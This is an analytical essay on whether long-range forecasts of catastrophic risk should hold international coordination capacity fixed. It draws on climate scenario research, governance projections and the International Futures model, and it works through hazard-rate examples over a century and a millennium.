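The path of the hazard depends partly on what the forecaster means by "fixed". If ability stays the same while problems get harder, the hazard rises. If ability keeps improving at today's rate, the hazard falls only if problems get harder more slowly than that. A constant success rate keeps the hazard constant only if dangerous problems do not become more frequent. If they came up every two and a half years instead of every five, the hazard would double even though states solved the same share of them.

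The total risk also stays low only if the hazard keeps falling indefinitely. If the decline stopped after a century, the hazard would stay at about 0.07 per cent a year, and the chance of failure over a millennium would be 54 per cent instead of 18.

### How climate researchers represent cooperation

Climate researchers have faced this issue for decades, because emissions in 2100 depend partly on whether countries cooperate. Many use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five stories about how the world might develop this century. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*, describe worlds of sustainable development, regional rivalry, inequality, fossil-fuelled growth and a middle road. Each pathway includes projections of population, education and income. Six computer models then turned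 these projections into emissions estimates, first without new climate policies and then with policies meant to reach a given target.

The researchers attached "shared policy assumptions" to each pathway, which include the dates when regions start to cooperate on climate policy:

- Under sustainability and inequality, all regions cooperate from 2020.
- On the middle road and under fossil-fuelled growth, regions join between 2020 and 2040.
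- Under regional rivalry, richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050. Climate policy also has little effect on farming and forests.

The story behind regional rivalry, as quoted in *SSP narratives*, includes only weak global institutions and "uneven coordination and cooperation". The dates make this an assumption that other researchers can check and change.

The next runs added a target of limiting warming to about 2°C. No model could meet it under regional rivalry. All but one met it under fossil-fuelled growth, as did every model run on the remaining pathways. The average carbon price needed was about $9 a tonne under sustainability and $25 under fossil-fuelled growth.

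Riahi and colleagues warn that a target may be possible in the real world even if a model cannot reach it. A model may fail because it lacks some technologies, limits how fast they spread, or cannot handle the high carbon price required. Politics can also block a change that is easy to make in a model. Riahi and colleagues therefore interpret the model failures under regional rivalry as a sign of greater risk, not as proof that the target is impossible.

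Besides late cooperation, the world of regional rivalry faces other obstacles, including a large, poor population, slow technological progress and an economy that uses energy inefficiently. The researchers chose policy assumptions that would reinforce these difficulties. This makes the scenario coherent, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from weak cooperation. To find out, a modeller could let every region join in 2020 and keep everything else the same.

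### Freezing policies in 2025

In 2026 climate researchers published a new set of seven scenarios. Earlier sets included worlds without climate policy, often called "business as usual". That label made sense at first, but governments have since adopted enough policies that it no longer fits (RealClimate, *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, 2026). In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimates how much warming each new scenario would cause by 2100. Four of them show most clearly how assumptions about policy and cooperation differ.

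| Scenario | What governments do | Warming by 2100 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Roll back climate policies as countries turn to rivalry | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| **Medium** | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| **High-to-Low** | Do little until mid-century, then cut emissions to net zero by 2100 | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| **Low** | Strengthen policies quickly | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

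The Medium scenario in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) holds institutions fixed, or at least climate policy. It includes only policies that governments were officially carrying out, and assumes that these continue and no new ones are added. It leaves out pledges and net-zero targets with no policy behind them. Technology and other areas of policy can still change.

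They stress that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. They assign no probabilities to the seven scenarios, because doing so would require judgements on which researchers in the field disagree.

The temperature in 2100 is a poor measure of how well countries have cooperated. The Medium and High-to-Low scenarios end only a tenth of a degree apart. But in High-to-Low, strong international institutions have helped bring emissions down to zero, while in Medium the world still emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and keeps warming.

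Van Vuuren and colleagues also asked the modellers to leave out the damage that climate change does to societies. Other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The models also represent only some kinds of damage. But the omission makes the High scenario less realistic, since severe warming could shrink the economies that cause the emissions or frighten governments into acting. In the High-to-Low scenario, governments may change course because of the damage they see.

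### Projecting how well countries will govern

In *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues let governance change over time instead of holding it fixed. Across 173 countries between 1995 and 2015, three things predicted a country's score on the World Bank's governance indicators well: income per person, the share of people with higher education, and the gap between men's and women's years of schooling. They then used each pathway's income and education projections to project governance up to 2100.

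Governance counts as weak here if a country scores below the 2015 median. In the regional rivalry scenario, about three billion people, or 30 per cent of the world's population, would still live in such countries in 2050, and about five billion would in 2100. In the middle-road scenario, the figure for 2050 is about 1.5 billion. In the sustainability scenario, weak governance would almost disappear by 2050.

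Part of this contrast comes from how Andrijevic and colleagues treated differences between countries that income and education do not explain, such as culture. They assumed that countries would converge in these respects by 2130 under sustainability and by 2250 on the middle road, but not at all under regional rivalry.

The data also can't support the projections' assumption that governance improves everywhere when the whole world gets richer. Under the World Bank's old method, the scores could show only that countries which developed faster than others tended to improve relative to them.

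Even under regional rivalry, no country's development reverses in the projections. The team call this "scenario optimism" and contrast it with Syria's rapid decline. Andrijevic (2023) later wrote that the projections could be too optimistic because the pathways were not designed to capture sudden political collapse.

These projections help forecast whether governments will be able to carry out their decisions. They help much less with forecasting races between states, because two well-governed countries can still race each other.

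### Base cases and the status quo

The Pardee Center at the University of Denver runs International Futures, a computer model of the world's population, economy, environment and politics. Its forecasts start from a "base case". According to the center's *What is the "Base Case" Forecast?*, the base case continues the trends and policy choices since the end of the Cold War, without major policy changes, unforeseen disasters or technological "game changers".

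Continuing these trends means that governance improves. Joshi, Hughes and Sisk (2015), in *Improving Governance for the Post-2015 Sustainable Development Goals*, used the model to forecast domestic security, state capacity and political inclusion in 183 countries up to 2060. Their base case showed worldwide gains in all three, and they compared it with more pessimistic and more optimistic runs. The forecast concerns governance within countries. They assumed that states would remain the main form of political organisation until at least 2050, although they accepted that states might eventually disappear.

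The base case therefore comes closest to keeping the rate of improvement the same. The parts of the model affect one another and can speed up or slow down a trend, so the base case isn't a simple extrapolation. Hughes (2004), in *The Base Case of International Futures (IFs)*, also warns against treating it as a best guess, since any single scenario is extremely unlikely to come true. The base case changes with every release of the model, so anyone who relies on it needs to say which version they used.

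A forecast about advanced AI has to account for technological breakthroughs, because they are its subject, although a forecast of child mortality in 2040 can reasonably leave them out.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) look much further ahead, to a million years and beyond. One of the futures they consider is a "status quo trajectory", in which civilisation remains broadly similar to today's. They admit that the term is fuzzy, because it can mean that a level, a trend, or a change in the trend continues. World population, for example, could stay at its present size, keep growing at its present rate, or keep growing more and more slowly, as it does now. For state capacity, the equivalents would be today's level, the rise since 1975, and the slowdown since about 2000.

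Baum and colleagues think status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of changes in the Sun and the wider universe. Assuming constant coordination capacity may be a sensible simplification for a few decades, but assuming it for a million years requires a reason, such as the extremely durable AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues consider feasible.

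### For and against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline makes the forecast's assumption about coordination capacity explicit. Two people who disagree about whether governments will reform can still agree on what would happen if they don't, and then argue about reform separately. Similarly, Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that they added no new policies to the Medium scenario so that researchers could measure what new policies would achieve.

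Holding capacity fixed also guards against wishful thinking. Forecasters can easily assume that governments will build an institution because the world needs one. In the most hopeful of the earlier climate scenarios, global emissions fell rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. Even in the most ambitious new scenario, warming exceeds 1.5°C before falling back.

But holding coordination capacity fixed while technology advances will usually make the future look worse than letting both change. People may also mistake the baseline for a prediction and then misjudge how much progress the world has made. The highest of the earlier climate scenarios led to roughly 1.7°C more warming than today's policies do. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to the old scenario never having been particularly likely. Someone who compares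 today's treaties with an imaginary world of constant war could similarly exaggerate what diplomacy has achieved.

A crisis can also change capacity quickly. American nuclear operators founded their inspection institute within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Suppose the annual risk of an irreversible failure starts at 0.2 per cent, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a limited disaster. If the first such disaster leads states to cooperate better and permanently halves the risk, the chance of an irreversible failure is about 15 per cent over a century and 67 per cent over a millennium. If the risk stayed at 0.2 per cent, the chances would be about 18 and 86 per cent.

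Crises can also damage cooperation. Growing fear of Russia led five of its neighbours to give notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. If the limited disaster doubled the hazard instead of halving it, the chance of failure would be about 24 per cent in a century and 98 per cent in a millennium. Ignoring crises could therefore make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

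### What a forecaster has to specify

None of this rules out holding capacity fixed, but a reader can interpret such a forecast only if the forecaster specifies the following:

- A measure: one option is to choose a reference problem, such as a verified limit on a technology that two rival powers can both hide, and estimate how long states would need to solve it. Assadi and Bostrom use thresholds instead, such as whether the world has strong multilateral coordination, so capacity could grow considerably without changing their forecasts.
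- A base date: a forecast that freezes the institutions of 2025, for example, still includes New START, which expired in February 2026.
- A path for difficulty: the forecaster should say how the number of parties, the gain from cheating, the ease of detection and the time available will change. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Governance 2025* (2010) took a similar approach, comparing existing institutions with the demands they would probably face over the next 15 years.
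- The feedbacks that are switched off: the main ones are crises, learning from experience, and AI's effects on negotiation, monitoring and cheating. A forecaster can leave them out for simplicity, but should say which way each would probably push the result.
- Alternative runs: at least one should have better coordination than the baseline and one worse, with the same technology in each. Otherwise nobody can tell which of the two caused the difference.

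Alternative runs can also vary coordination by field. *Competitive Coexistence*, a 2040 scenario from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes a world in which the United States and China protect their trade with each other and the risk of a major war is low, but they compete for technological dominance and leaders put off hard choices about the climate. A single coordination score would hide these differences, which matter because a race for advanced AI would depend much more on the rivalry over technology than on trade.

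To turn such runs into a prediction, the forecaster also has to give each one a probability. Suppose the constant hazard rate gets 50 per cent, the falling one 30 per cent and the rising one 20 per cent. The overall chance of failure within a century is then about 18 per cent, the same as with the constant rate alone. Within a millennium it is 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent with the constant rate alone.

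The run with the falling hazard accounts for about a third of the chance of surviving the century, roughly in line with its probability. But it accounts for almost four fifths of the chance of surviving the millennium, because the world seldom lasts that long in the other two runs. The most important number in a thousand-year forecast may therefore be the probability that coordination keeps improving faster than the problems get harder, which a fixed baseline leaves out.
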